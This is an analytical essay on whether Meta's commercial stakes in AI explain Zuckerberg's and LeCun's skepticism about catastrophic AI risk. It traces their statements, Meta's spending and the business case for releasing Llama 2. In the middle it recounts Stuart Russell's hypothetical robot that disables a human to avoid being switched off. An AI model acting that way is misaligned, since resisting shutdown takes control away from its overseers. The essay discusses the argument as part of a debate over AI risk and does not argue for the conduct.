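# Whether Meta's commercial interests explain its leaders' dismissal of AI risk

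## The charge against Meta's leaders and how to test it

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is also a large developer of artificial intelligence. For years its leaders have publicly debated catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes deaths on a mass scale, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. The heads of some rival companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, have long warned of this risk. Meta's best-known figures have mostly leaned towards risk skepticism, the view that the danger is negligible, remote or easily managed. Critics say this is because Meta would lose money if people took the danger seriously. This is a motive charge, an accusation that someone holds or states a view because it serves their interests.

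The charge needs more support than the fact that Meta is a business. A strong version goes roughly like this. Meta is spending so heavily on AI that it has little room to be wrong, and public alarm would bring rules that slow its releases and hold it responsible for what other people do with its models. Its leaders believe the alarm is misplaced, and the policies they recommend based on that belief also suit the company in areas as different as copyright, electricity and chip exports. That many matches need an explanation, even though one alone would mean little.

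In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a 6,500-word essay on the future of AI. The journalist Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that the essay's proposals "map neatly to Meta's commercial interests". Newton argued that faster approval of data centers would help Meta because it is building them, and that export controls on advanced chips hold back its Chinese competitors. He said looser limits on training data would help Meta against the writers and artists who are suing it, and legal protection for distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, would let it learn from the companies ahead of it. Newton also noted that Meta has set up four political action committees (bodies that raise and spend money on elections) to fight AI rules in the American states, and planned to spend $65 million in 2026.

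### The leaders and the business

The word "dismissal" fits the three people whom critics usually have in mind rather unevenly.

Zuckerberg, who founded Meta and still controls it, is a risk skeptic of the kind who thinks the danger can be managed. His essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, lists human control over superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all fields, among the concerns that matter. He differs from people who worry about AI risk in his remedy. He wants everyone to have a superintelligent agent, and expects the agents and their owners to check one another as competing interests do in an economy. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk backed the idea. Zuckerberg replied that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, according to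 ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, is much blunter. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, and has since disagreed with both about how dangerous AI is. In a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he stood by his description of existential fears as "preposterous". He thought that language models such as ChatGPT would not lead to truly intelligent machines, and that engineers would make such machines safe as they had made airliners safe, through long and careful work.

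A charge that all three men dismiss AI risk is wrong about Alexandr Wang. Wang, chief AI officer since 2025, came to Meta from Scale AI, a training-data supplier in which Meta invested $14.3 billion. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that on 22 November 2026, after a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's Claude model, Wang wrote that superintelligence was arriving soon and that humans might lose control of it.

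The company these leaders speak for, or spoke for, had revenue of $201.0 billion in 2025, of which $196.2 billion, or 97.6 percent, came from advertisers (Meta, 2026). Its capital expenditure, the money it puts into lasting assets such as data centers and the chips inside them, was $72.2 billion that year. By October 2026 it expected to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion over the year, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Most of that is for AI. The middle of the range is about 1.7 times Meta's operating profit for 2025, and in the third quarter of 2026 the company's free cash flow, the cash left over after such investment, fell below zero. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Meta's chief financial officer had warned that failure of the AI bet would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Meta therefore has a clear commercial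 interest in how people see AI risk, because if governments or customers took fright at advanced AI, it would be left with expensive data centers it could not fully use.

The way Meta has released its models gives it another commercial reason to dislike talk of catastrophe. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine how it responds to a prompt. The maker of an open-weight model publishes those numbers, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. People can use a closed model only through its maker's own products or paid interface. The industry often calls open-weight models "open source", somewhat loosely, since the maker may keep back the training data and other ingredients. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) reports that Meta published the Llama family of models from 2023, then turned to models that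 it could keep to itself and charge for, and in August 2026 announced a new open-weight model called Muse Glimmer. Giving a model away can be profitable if cheap AI makes Meta's other products more attractive and rivals' paid models less so. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so a law that treated powerful models as dangerous goods would burden a company that publishes weights more than one that never does.

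All of this gives Meta's leaders a conflict of interest, meaning that what they gain depends on what they conclude or say. That alone doesn't show that they have done anything wrong. LeCun acknowledged to TIME that working at Meta "colors my opinion, to some extent", but said the motives he saw from inside were not the ones outsiders imagined. Newton has a conflict of interest too, because his fiancé works at Anthropic, and he discloses this at the start of the column. Disclosure tells readers where a bias might lie, but they still have to check whether it is there.

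### Insincerity, motivated reasoning and selection

People who make the charge rarely say what they think the speaker's state of mind is. A typical example is PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us?*, a 2024 report on LeCun's remark that the threat was "complete B.S.". Its headline called this the attitude to expect from a company with so much at stake, without explaining further. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, was more specific and distinguished two readings of Zuckerberg's August essay: cynical cover for his business interests, or a sincere expression of confused values. There are other possibilities. Business interests may influence a sincere belief, and a company can end up with a convenient opinion without anyone there adjusting their own views to suit it.

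If Meta's leaders are insincere, meaning that they say what they do not believe, the company's private record should differ from its public one. Internal messages, security arrangements or spending would show a worry that the leaders deny in public. Their public position should also change quickly when the company's needs change, because they hold it only for convenience, and they should drop it once they have nothing more to gain. Yank-Jacobs offers one piece of history that points this way. In early 2018 Zuckerberg promised to clean up Facebook by policing it more actively, and by 2019 he was arguing that platforms which took too much responsibility for what people could say were the real threat to free expression. The reversal was fast, but it concerned another subject, and a sincere change of mind would have looked the same. As for conduct, Zuckerberg says that Meta held back its Muse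 agent, an AI assistant, for several months over safety and security. This suggests that he takes ordinary product safety seriously, but it is hardly evidence of what he privately thinks about extinction.

Motivated reasoning, believing what is convenient, would leave no such gap between what the speaker says and believes. It would show in how the speaker handles evidence, accepting arguments for the welcome conclusion easily and scrutinizing arguments against it. The August essay has a passage that looks like this. On biological weapons, Zuckerberg asks for humility because there are few precedents, and proposes to adjust Meta's strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. On competition with China, where precedents are no more plentiful, he says that delaying American models by even a month could add significant risk. He wants to see examples of harm before acting on the first danger but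 not the second. However, people also reason this unevenly about matters in which they have no stake, so the pattern is evidence of a bias but not of its source. A view formed by motivated reasoning would tend to shift with the speaker's interest over years, while an insincere one could change in a week. The motivated view could also outlast the interest, since by then the speaker really believes it.

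With selection, Meta hires and keeps people because they already hold the view. Each of them may be honest. Their opinions would date from before the job and survive it, and their private messages would show no sign of insincerity. The evidence would be in whom the company recruits and promotes, who leaves, and whether its position changes when its people are replaced rather than when they change their minds. LeCun is the natural candidate. Zuckerberg is a poor one because nobody hired him and nobody can fire him. Wang, whom Meta recruited at enormous cost, also fits badly because he now warns of losing control. If a company picks skeptics, an outsider learns little more from ten of them on its payroll than from one, even if all ten are sincere.

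### Why a convenient view may have another cause

Even if every item on Newton's list is right and Zuckerberg's opinions do serve Meta, it doesn't follow that he holds them for that reason. The most obvious alternative is that his beliefs shaped Meta's interests. A founder who thinks that AI is manageable and that wide access to it is good will build a company that profits if he is right, and someone who thought publishing weights was reckless would presumably not have published Llama. His opinions would then match Meta's interests just as closely as they would if the charge were true.

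People with no such interest can also reach the same view. Mike Masnick, who has criticized Meta for years, says in Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) that he agrees with almost everything in Zuckerberg's essay about open models and the danger of concentrated power, and has long argued for it himself. His agreement shows that people can find the argument persuasive without owning Meta shares. But the soundness of the argument is separate from Zuckerberg's reasons for making it. Masnick does not trust him at all on the subject, and his observation that Zuckerberg discovered the dangers of concentration at about the time Meta fell behind in AI bears on Zuckerberg's motive.

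The charge is also hard to test because a large company has so many interests that at least one will fit almost anything its leaders say. Zuckerberg's essay opposes restrictions on American use of foreign open-weight models. Such restrictions would keep Chinese competitors away from Meta's customers, so he seems to be arguing against his company's advantage. A critic can reply that a ban on foreign open models might lead to a ban on Meta's. That may be true, but if supporting the restrictions and opposing them would both have confirmed the charge, neither is evidence for it. The essay's promise to give Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models can also be read either way. Some readers will see a real surrender of authority, and others an empty gesture, since Meta's founder controls the company.

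If Zuckerberg had spent the past decade warning of catastrophe, critics could have accused him of a commercial motive for that too. They could have said he was seeking regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the firms it should restrain, for example by writing safety rules too costly for small competitors to meet. Meta's leaders make similar accusations against the closed labs. The August essay says that labs which train powerful models and keep them for themselves create the most dangerous situation of all, however much they "rationalize" it as responsibility. This is an almost explicit charge of motivated reasoning. If holding a convenient view were enough to prove motive, the charge would hold against both camps, and the public would have learned nothing about AI.

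### Five tests

A case can help separate the explanations if either Meta's commercial interest or its leaders' belief changes or is absent while the other remains. Meta's history has several such cases, and five tests help to interpret them.

The simplest test is to ask whether the view came before the interest. If the speaker gave the same opinion for the same reasons when they had no stake in it, that would count heavily against both insincerity and motivated reasoning. It would not count against selection, which requires that the speaker already held the view. If the speaker had no opinion before, or the opposite one, and adopted the present one as the money arrived, that would support the charge. Yank-Jacobs applies a rough version of the test to Meta's rivals, observing that Altman and Amodei were worrying in public during the 2010s, whatever one makes of their business interests now.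 But the interest is hard to date. Llama appeared in 2023 and the largest spending came later, but Meta had relied on AI to find hate speech on Facebook for years before that, and LeCun, who defended those systems to TIME, was already on its staff. An opinion from 2016 would therefore predate the interest in open weights, but not every interest.

A second test is whether the leaders' views change when the company's interests do. Meta moved away from open weights in 2025 and partly back in 2026, which makes this test possible. The charge would be much stronger if its leaders began to find open release dangerous just when they had a closed model to sell, and found it safe again when they had an open one to promote. If they kept making an argument after it had become awkward for the company, that would weaken the charge. The order of events matters, because a leader who changes his mind first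 and then changes the strategy is behaving as an honest person should. The reasons given matter too. AI systems became far more capable over those years, and a new opinion based on new evidence is no sign of bad faith, provided that the evidence was really new and the speaker had not dismissed the same evidence a year earlier.

One way to test the charge is to see whether skeptics change their views after leaving the company, when they no longer depend on its salary or need to please it. If they soften or recant soon afterwards, that is some of the strongest evidence the charge could have. If their views stay the same, it is hard to believe they were insincere. Motivated reasoning is harder to rule out, because habits of thought and public commitments outlast a job, and someone who has called a fear preposterous in front of the whole profession has a reputation to protect. A scientist who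 leaves to start his own company also has a new conflict of interest, and the more the new position shares the old incentive, the weaker the test.

Comparing Meta with other firms tests the charge in a similar way, without waiting for anyone to resign. The charge is stronger if companies' opinions about catastrophic AI risk match their commercial interests. It is weaker if companies that would profit from alarm are as calm as Meta, or if companies with interests like Meta's warn of the danger. A firm in a different business can still be a bad comparison. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, sided with Zuckerberg against a slowdown in September 2026 and said that companies should "run as fast as they can" unless they find a product unsafe. But a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's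 sales, so Huang's agreement does not weaken the charge against Zuckerberg. Even if opinions matched interests perfectly, the interests might not explain the opinions, because people's views on AI risk may influence which sort of company they found.

The final test is whether anyone at Meta speaks against their own interest. Such statements are hard to explain by convenience, and if people can make them and keep their jobs, selection becomes a weaker explanation too. Unbroken silence would support the charge, but only modestly, since employees keep quiet for many reasons. Stronger evidence would be that those who spoke up lost their influence. Wang's warning shows how hard it is to judge whether a statement really goes against the speaker's interest. It came in the week that the Nasdaq stock index lost its entire gain for 2026, as *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported,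 which was a bad time for a company with Meta's spending to alarm anyone. Wang also criticised the habit of treating superintelligence as inevitable, while running a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. But he singled out AI systems improving themselves without limit, which Zuckerberg had already urged the industry not to race towards, and a general reluctance to pursue this would not harm Meta if its rivals were further along. A clearer case may be Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research. In July 2026 Song joined more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in asking the American government for a framework to slow development down, two months before Zuckerberg declined to support a slowdown.

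## What Zuckerberg and LeCun said about AI risk before Meta released Llama

For the timing test, Meta's commercial interest in AI can be dated from the release of Llama in 2023 or from December 2013, when Facebook, as Meta was called until 2021, hired LeCun to set up a research laboratory. By then, its engineers were already using machine learning, software that finds patterns in data, to decide what people saw in their News Feeds. The test gives different results for the two dates, and for Zuckerberg and LeCun.

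### LeCun's views when Facebook hired him

There is little record of LeCun's views from before he joined Facebook. A few months before Facebook hired him, while he was a professor at New York University, he posted a kind of open letter to the media on the social network Google+, which Gary Marcus quoted in *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again* (2014). LeCun complained that AI had "died" about four times in fifty years because people made wild claims, often to impress investors or funding agencies, and could not deliver. This had happened twice to neural networks, the technique on which he had built his career. So he distrusted grand predictions about AI before Facebook paid him, and he had personal reasons to. Someone who doubts that humanlike machines are near will probably also doubt that they are about to kill everyone, but that is an inference, because LeCun was complaining about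 hype and not discussing catastrophe.

LeCun discussed AI risk briefly about a week after his appointment. In The Daily Beast's *Facebook's Robot Philosopher King*, he played down the idea of robot overlords, saying that the neural networks of the day were tiny compared with any animal's brain. At about the same time, he told Ball, who interviewed him for New York University, that machines as intelligent as humans were "far away". He compared earlier researchers, who had thought they were on the way there, to people driving through fog towards a brick wall. He repeated the comparison in February 2014, when Piatetsky (2014), in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, asked him about the singularity, the idea that AI progress will accelerate out of control. LeCun expected machines to rival human intelligence eventually but did not believe in the singularity, since growth that looks exponential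 may be the early part of a curve that flattens out. He added that futurists have an incentive to make bold predictions, so he too was questioning motives, though mildly and as a skeptic.

These interviews don't strictly pass the timing test, because LeCun had already taken the job. But a week is little time for a salary to change a scientist's mind about his own field, and he seems to have already had the argument when he joined. He also depended on Facebook less than most employees do. He told Ball that he had twice refused to leave the university or New York, and joined only when Facebook let him keep his academic post part-time.

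LeCun's tone did become harsher over time. In May 2014, he said on Reddit that machines capable of threatening humanity were very far off and that there was time to think about them. He also called the threat "a problem we have to take very seriously", as people had with biotechnology and nuclear technology. By early 2016 he was calling an AI apocalypse extremely unlikely, and in 2023 he called the threat "preposterous". A critic could see this gradual change as motivated reasoning. However, people warning about AI had also become much louder. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which brought the subject to a wide audience, came out in the summer of 2014, and that August Elon Musk tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In a 2015 interview with IEEE Spectrum, LeCun said that people who hype AI are either dishonest or self-deluded and make life harder for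 serious scientists. He may have grown harsher because he was annoyed. His main claim, that the danger is remote and engineers will have time to deal with it, hardly changed.

### The dinner with Musk

Zuckerberg thought Musk was being alarmist, and on 19 November 2014 he invited Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) describes how LeCun, another researcher from the new laboratory, and two other Facebook executives joined the meal and tried to convince Musk that he was wrong. Musk did not change his mind and, by LeCun's account, told the table, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous."

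In his later book *Genius Makers*, Metz wrote that Zuckerberg invited Musk because he wanted him to tone down his warnings about AI. Zuckerberg was worried that lawmakers would come to see Facebook, and other companies that had suddenly rushed into AI, as a danger to the world.

Metz's account of the dinner is the best evidence from before Llama that commercial interests drove the dismissal of AI risk. If he is right, Zuckerberg had connected talk of catastrophe with lawmakers' attitudes as early as 2014 and had tried to quiet it. But the story explains why Zuckerberg wanted Musk to stop, not why he thought Musk was wrong. A company can have a business reason to want a claim stopped even when the claim is false. Also, neither Zuckerberg nor Musk would discuss the dinner in detail for Metz's 2018 article, so the motive given in the book may be other people's impression.

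The dinner is also some evidence that Zuckerberg and his researchers were sincere. If they had privately shared Musk's fear, they could have asked him to be discreet. Instead, they argued with him about whether his fear was justified, and took the same side in private as they later took in public. The evidence would be stronger if the guest had been a colleague, since Musk could have repeated any admission to a very large audience.

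A few weeks later Musk telephoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on self-driving cars at Tesla. Musk also had a business that needed AI, yet he kept warning about the technology, so a commercial stake in AI does not reliably make someone skeptical of its risks.

### Zuckerberg's public statements

When an interviewer asked Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". In a live video in July 2017, he called people who drum up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". According to Metz, his reason was that panic so early in AI's development could threaten benefits such as self-driving cars and better health care. Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

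The date matters more than the insults. *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (Samuelson, 2017) reports that Musk had called for swift government regulation that same month. Zuckerberg had reportedly feared in 2014 that alarm about AI would lead to demands for rules, and he was now speaking against that alarm just as the best-known alarmist was making such a demand. But anyone who sincerely thought the alarm mistaken would also have had most reason to speak then.

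Two days after the video, Zuckerberg wrote a longer post. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, reports its optimism about medicine and driving. The passage in City A.M.'s *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk are embroiled in a geeky spat* adds that AI would improve Facebook's own products by showing people better content in News Feed and more relevant search results, and that every improvement in AI methods would improve all of these systems. Zuckerberg was quite open that the research he was defending was good for his company, so he was probably not trying to hide a commercial motive.

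By April 2018 Zuckerberg had another reason to want lawmakers to trust AI. Members of Congress questioned him for two days about privacy and misinformation, and he said in part that AI would help Facebook fix its problems. But he also acknowledged that many of the company's AI systems made decisions in ways that people did not really understand. This suggests that he would concede particular weaknesses in AI when pressed, while still thinking the doomsday scenarios foolish.

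### LeCun's published reasons

Zuckerberg said little about why an AI takeover was unlikely. LeCun argued the point at length, so readers can check whether he was adjusting his arguments to suit Meta.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, reproduced a Facebook post in which LeCun compared a world-conquering robot to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. He wrote that engineers would have to make many stupid mistakes together to build one, that any risk was decades away, and that if somebody built a malevolent machine, others could build a specialized one solely to destroy it. LeCun labeled the post as not really serious. Muehlhauser, who had run a research institute concerned with AI risk, replied that the people LeCun was mocking also thought the danger was decades off, and that they feared a capable machine that did harm while pursuing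 a badly chosen goal, not a malevolent one. City A.M.'s *Phew! Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat* covered a question session on the website Quora in which LeCun granted that an existential threat was not impossible, but said "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen".

In January 2016 Google's DeepMind laboratory unveiled AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the European champion at the board game Go. Metz reports that two weeks earlier LeCun had said such a machine was unlikely to exist. This gave LeCun reason to doubt his sense of timing, yet that February he still put any danger decades away. A year later he told Castellanos (2017), in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*, much the same about human-level AI. AlphaGo's success had surprised other leading researchers too, and a program that plays only Go is little evidence of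 how soon a machine will be able to do everything else, so keeping to his forecast need not have been a refusal to learn from unwelcome evidence.

LeCun stated his view most fully in September 2019 in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. The article argues that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors. Evolution gave animals a survival instinct, but nobody has to give one to a machine, whose intelligence can serve whatever goals its makers choose. Citing orangutans, which are intelligent and mostly solitary and whose females do not seek dominance, the article links dominance to testosterone more than to intelligence. It accepts other risks, including AI weapons, lost jobs, greater inequality and failures in life-critical systems. It does not list social media,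 although that was the business of LeCun's employer and already a subject of public complaint.

Other researchers began to argue with LeCun almost as soon as he posted the article on Facebook. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, answered with a simple mathematical model. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off, and the robot has a button that would disable the human first. However small the chance of being switched off, the best strategy for fetching coffee includes pressing the button. The robot protects itself because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, even though it has no instinct to survive or dominate. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, which is why researchers call the idea instrumental convergence.

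LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, or without a way to add more later. He also said that a specialized machine built to stop a rogue one would win if it had similar computing power. He had called this idea a joke in 2016, but now offered it seriously without any new support. That could be a sign of motivated reasoning, although he may have been partly serious the first time.

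LeCun cited Facebook, his employer, as proof that people correct bad objectives. He said the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell replied that this supported his own point, because Facebook had given a system that reached billions of people the wrong goal and had changed it only afterwards. LeCun thought the episode unremarkable, since every society has to revise its laws and incentives when they have bad effects. His job plainly influenced which examples came to mind and how forgiving he was of them. That fits what he later told TIME about Meta coloring his opinion, but this kind of influence is much weaker than adopting the opinion for Meta's sake.

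By the end, LeCun was trying to state what the two sides agreed on. Nobody can foresee every effect of a fixed goal, he wrote, so people must be able to change a machine's goals when problems appear. He thought the two sides still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a very powerful machine whose bad goals nobody could change. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal also joined the discussion and took a middle position. He thought it was not too early to study the problem, but agreed with LeCun that it was quite unlike the Terminator stories in the media.

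LeCun repeated several of these arguments after Meta released Llama. In his 2023 interview with TIME, he again used the orangutan example and the comparison with airliners that he had made to Russell. He was already making these arguments before the release, so he did not invent them to defend an open-weight model.

### What Facebook already stood to gain

Facebook had many other uses for AI in these years. LeCun told The Daily Beast that his short-term goals included ad placement and messaging, and that in the longer term the laboratory would help Facebook understand its users well enough to choose their news. Popular Science's 2015 profile *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab* describes face recognition for tagging photographs, a translation service with 330 million users, and software that might one day find banned videos more cheaply than the contractors then doing the work.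 LeCun said that a good idea could reach 1.5 billion people within a month. Public fear of AI or government restrictions on it would have put all of this at risk.

The profile also shows that openness was useful to Facebook long before it released Llama in 2023. LeCun believed that a lab had to be very open about its research to attract the best people, and his team published nearly everything it did and released much of its code. But publishing papers and code is very different from releasing an open-weight model, and LeCun was arguing with Musk and Russell about machines that nobody yet knew how to build.

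Both men were skeptical before Meta released Llama, so open weights cannot be the origin of their skepticism, though the later business could have given them a reason to keep it or state it more forcefully. The dates are much weaker evidence against a broader commercial motive for Zuckerberg, because all his known statements on the subject came after Facebook had begun to invest in AI, and the reported reason for the dinner was to avoid trouble with lawmakers. LeCun probably already had his doubts when he joined Facebook, given his complaint about hype and the interviews from his first weeks there.

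The remaining possible explanation is selection, though Facebook does not seem to have sought out a skeptic of AI risk. LeCun told Ball that the company had called both him and Bengio for advice on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, and that he at first suggested other people for the job. Skeptics would also have been easy to find. As late as 2018, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. But the job itself must have put some people off, since anyone who thought it reckless to build humanlike machines was unlikely to agree to lead a laboratory that was trying to build them.

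LeCun took the job and remained a skeptic, while Bengio stayed in Montreal and by 2023 was warning of extinction. Their different employers may help explain this, though their friend Geoffrey Hinton spent the same decade working for Google, which also relies on advertising, and came to share Bengio's concern. Hinton began his public warnings as he left Google in 2023, so his case does not show that he would have felt free to give them while he worked there.

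## The business case for releasing Llama 2

Open weights became part of Meta's business in the summer of 2023, when the company released Llama 2 free for commercial use. Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from LeCun, who has described it twice. Goldman (2024) interviewed him and several colleagues for Fortune's *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* while he still worked at Meta. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* covers a talk he gave at the VivaTech conference in 2026, after he had left. The two accounts agree on the main points, even though he was free to tell the story differently after leaving.

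### How Meta decided

Meta had reason to be nervous about releasing language models. In November 2022 its research laboratory released Galactica, a chatbot trained on scientific texts, which cited papers that did not exist and described the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta took it down after three days. When the laboratory finished the first Llama in February 2023, it gave the weights only to researchers who applied, with no commercial license. LeCun explained on X that after the last release people "threw vitriol at our face". Within weeks somebody leaked the model, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop it from spreading.

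The leak prompted two American senators to write to Zuckerberg in June about the danger of fraud, malware, harassment and privacy violations. It also led developers and companies to write to Zuckerberg, LeCun and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, asking for a model they could legally adapt. With such a model, a law firm could train its own version and own the result. LeCun told Goldman that people said an open Llama could create an entire industry, "like a new internet".

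Meta's leaders began holding weekly calls about whether to publish the next version. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who ran the research laboratory, wanted a wide release. LeCun said in 2026 that Bosworth had argued for it as vehemently as he had. They thought an open Llama would improve faster and at lower cost, which would help Meta catch up with OpenAI and Google. Meta badly needed to catch up because its expensive bet on the metaverse, a set of virtual worlds, had failed to attract users, its share price had hit a seven-year low, and it had laid off thousands.

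Other executives worried that Meta might never be able to charge for the model once customers were used to getting it free, and that the company might face legal consequences if someone used the model for a hacking spree. In this account, misuse came up mainly as a legal risk. Nobody in either account raises the possibility of mass deaths or of losing control of AI. That may be because the story comes from people who won the argument, or because Llama 2 was too weak to prompt the thought. But there is no sign that anyone at Meta had to overcome a fear of catastrophe before releasing it.

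Zuckerberg consulted "everybody who was either for, anti, or in the middle", according to Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, then made the decision himself. In 2024, LeCun recalled him saying "Okay, we're just going to do it"; in 2026, he recalled Zuckerberg announcing the decision and then saying "Tell me how." Zuckerberg controls about 61 percent of the shareholder votes, so nobody could have overruled him. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. Zuckerberg's public reason was that a more open ecosystem would bring more progress, as *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023) reported that day. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had already predicted that within a few years everyone would see that publishing AI models was "just not wise".

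The case for release was therefore commercial from the start, but LeCun's reasons were not only commercial. He told Goldman that when Zuckerberg approached him in 2013, he first asked Zuckerberg whether Facebook would publish its work. He had wanted openness for ten years before Meta had a language model to give away, and in 2023 he could finally show his colleagues that openness might make money.

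### The reasons Zuckerberg gave

A year later, when Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He argues in it that openness makes AI safer, but he spends much of the essay explaining why giving models away is good for Meta.

Zuckerberg's most personal reason was his frustration with Apple. Meta reaches people largely through phones whose software Apple and Google control, and Apple takes a cut of Meta's revenue and decides which features it may offer. Zuckerberg did not want another company to have that power over Meta's use of AI. He had made the same complaint on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2024, saying that Apple's refusal to allow some features upset him more than its fees. This is a good reason for Meta to build its own model but a weaker reason to publish it, since a private model would also free Meta from depending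 on its rivals.

Zuckerberg's justification for releasing Llama depended on the claim that it would improve if other people used it. Outside programmers would find faults, write tools and discover cheaper ways to run the model, and Meta could use the results in its own products. He told investors in late 2024 that this was better than being "on an island", building a model that nobody else in the industry was standardizing around.

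He also hoped that Llama would become a common standard, as the free operating system Linux had. A company gains from setting a standard, even if it doesn't charge for it, because suppliers and programmers fit their own work to its designs. Meta had already benefited in this way from the Open Compute Project, through which it published its server and data center designs. Zuckerberg told Patel that the industry adopted the designs, manufacturers produced the equipment in larger volumes, prices fell, and Meta saved billions of dollars.

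Finally, he pointed out that Meta does not make its money by selling access to models, so releasing one would not undercut its revenue as it would for a closed company. According to TIME's report on the essay, he also suggested that his rivals lobbied against open models because they sell access to their own.

### Why a company might want AI models to be cheap

Economists call two products complements if people usually buy them together, as they do cars and fuel. The programmer Joel Spolsky gave the classic account of what this means for software companies in Joel on Software's *Strategy Letter V* (2002). When flights to Miami become cheaper, more people fly there and demand for hotel rooms rises, so a hotel owner would like flights to be as cheap as possible. Spolsky calls the lowest price that can last the commodity price, which arises when many suppliers compete to sell goods that buyers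 cannot tell apart. A company can therefore gain by turning its product's complement into a commodity.

Microsoft did this with the personal computer. It deliberately kept its operating system license to IBM non-exclusive so that it could sell the same system to other firms, and hundreds of them copied IBM's machine. Competition among those firms made computers cheap, so people bought more of them and Microsoft sold more operating systems. *Laws of Tech*, a later essay on the pattern, says such a company dominates one layer of a technology while encouraging so much competition in the next layer that no other monopolist can appear there.

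Meta's version is less obvious, because Facebook is free to use and the company sells its users' attention to advertisers. Cheap AI models help advertisers write more ads and help users make more content for one another, and both can make space in the feed more valuable. In 2024, Meta already had text tools for advertisers that ran on Llama. Patrick Wendell of Databricks, which hosts Llama for its customers, thought Zuckerberg also wanted to stop one or two companies from controlling all access to AI. He told Goldman that giving the technology away was a way of "commoditizing the market".

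An example with invented numbers shows how cheaper models can affect two companies differently. One sells access to its model, and the other sells advertising and uses its own model to improve its service. Each spends $500 million a year developing its model and makes a profit of $300 million. The model seller supplies 100 million units of use at $10 each, and each unit costs it $2 to run. Then a good free model appears, and competition cuts the price to $4 a unit. Customers respond by using twice as much. Cheap AI brings the advertising company more content and more advertisements, and its revenue rises by 10 percent.

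| Invented figures, $ million a year | Model seller, price $10 | Model seller, price $4 | Advertising company, price $10 | Advertising company, price $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Running costs | 200 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Model development | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Profit or loss | 300 | −100 | 300 | 400 |

The model seller goes from a healthy profit to a loss, although its customers use twice as much of its product. The advertising company earns $100 million more. It might even gain by publishing its own model to bring the price down. If it could have made $60 million a year by selling access, publishing would still leave it $40 million better off than if it had kept the model closed and the price had stayed high.

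This result depends on the assumed 10 percent rise in advertising revenue. If the rise were less than 6 percent, the company would have done better to keep its model and sell access. People might also start to spend their time with an AI assistant instead of the feed, in which case the company would have given its rivals the product its users wanted. If that cost it 20 percent of its advertising revenue, its profit would fall to $100 million. Zuckerberg recognized this risk. He told Patel that if the model became "more of the product itself", a company that published it would be "commoditizing yourself", though he did not think Meta was in that position yet.

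He preferred to talk about costs. Meta expected to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI over time, perhaps $100 billion or more. If outsiders found a way to do the work 10 percent more efficiently, Meta would save billions or tens of billions, which he said was "probably worth a lot by itself". He added that publishing Llama gave away no great advantage if other companies had models about as good. The argument holds even if cheap AI doesn't help Meta sell more advertising, but it requires outsiders to find savings that Meta's own engineers would have missed.

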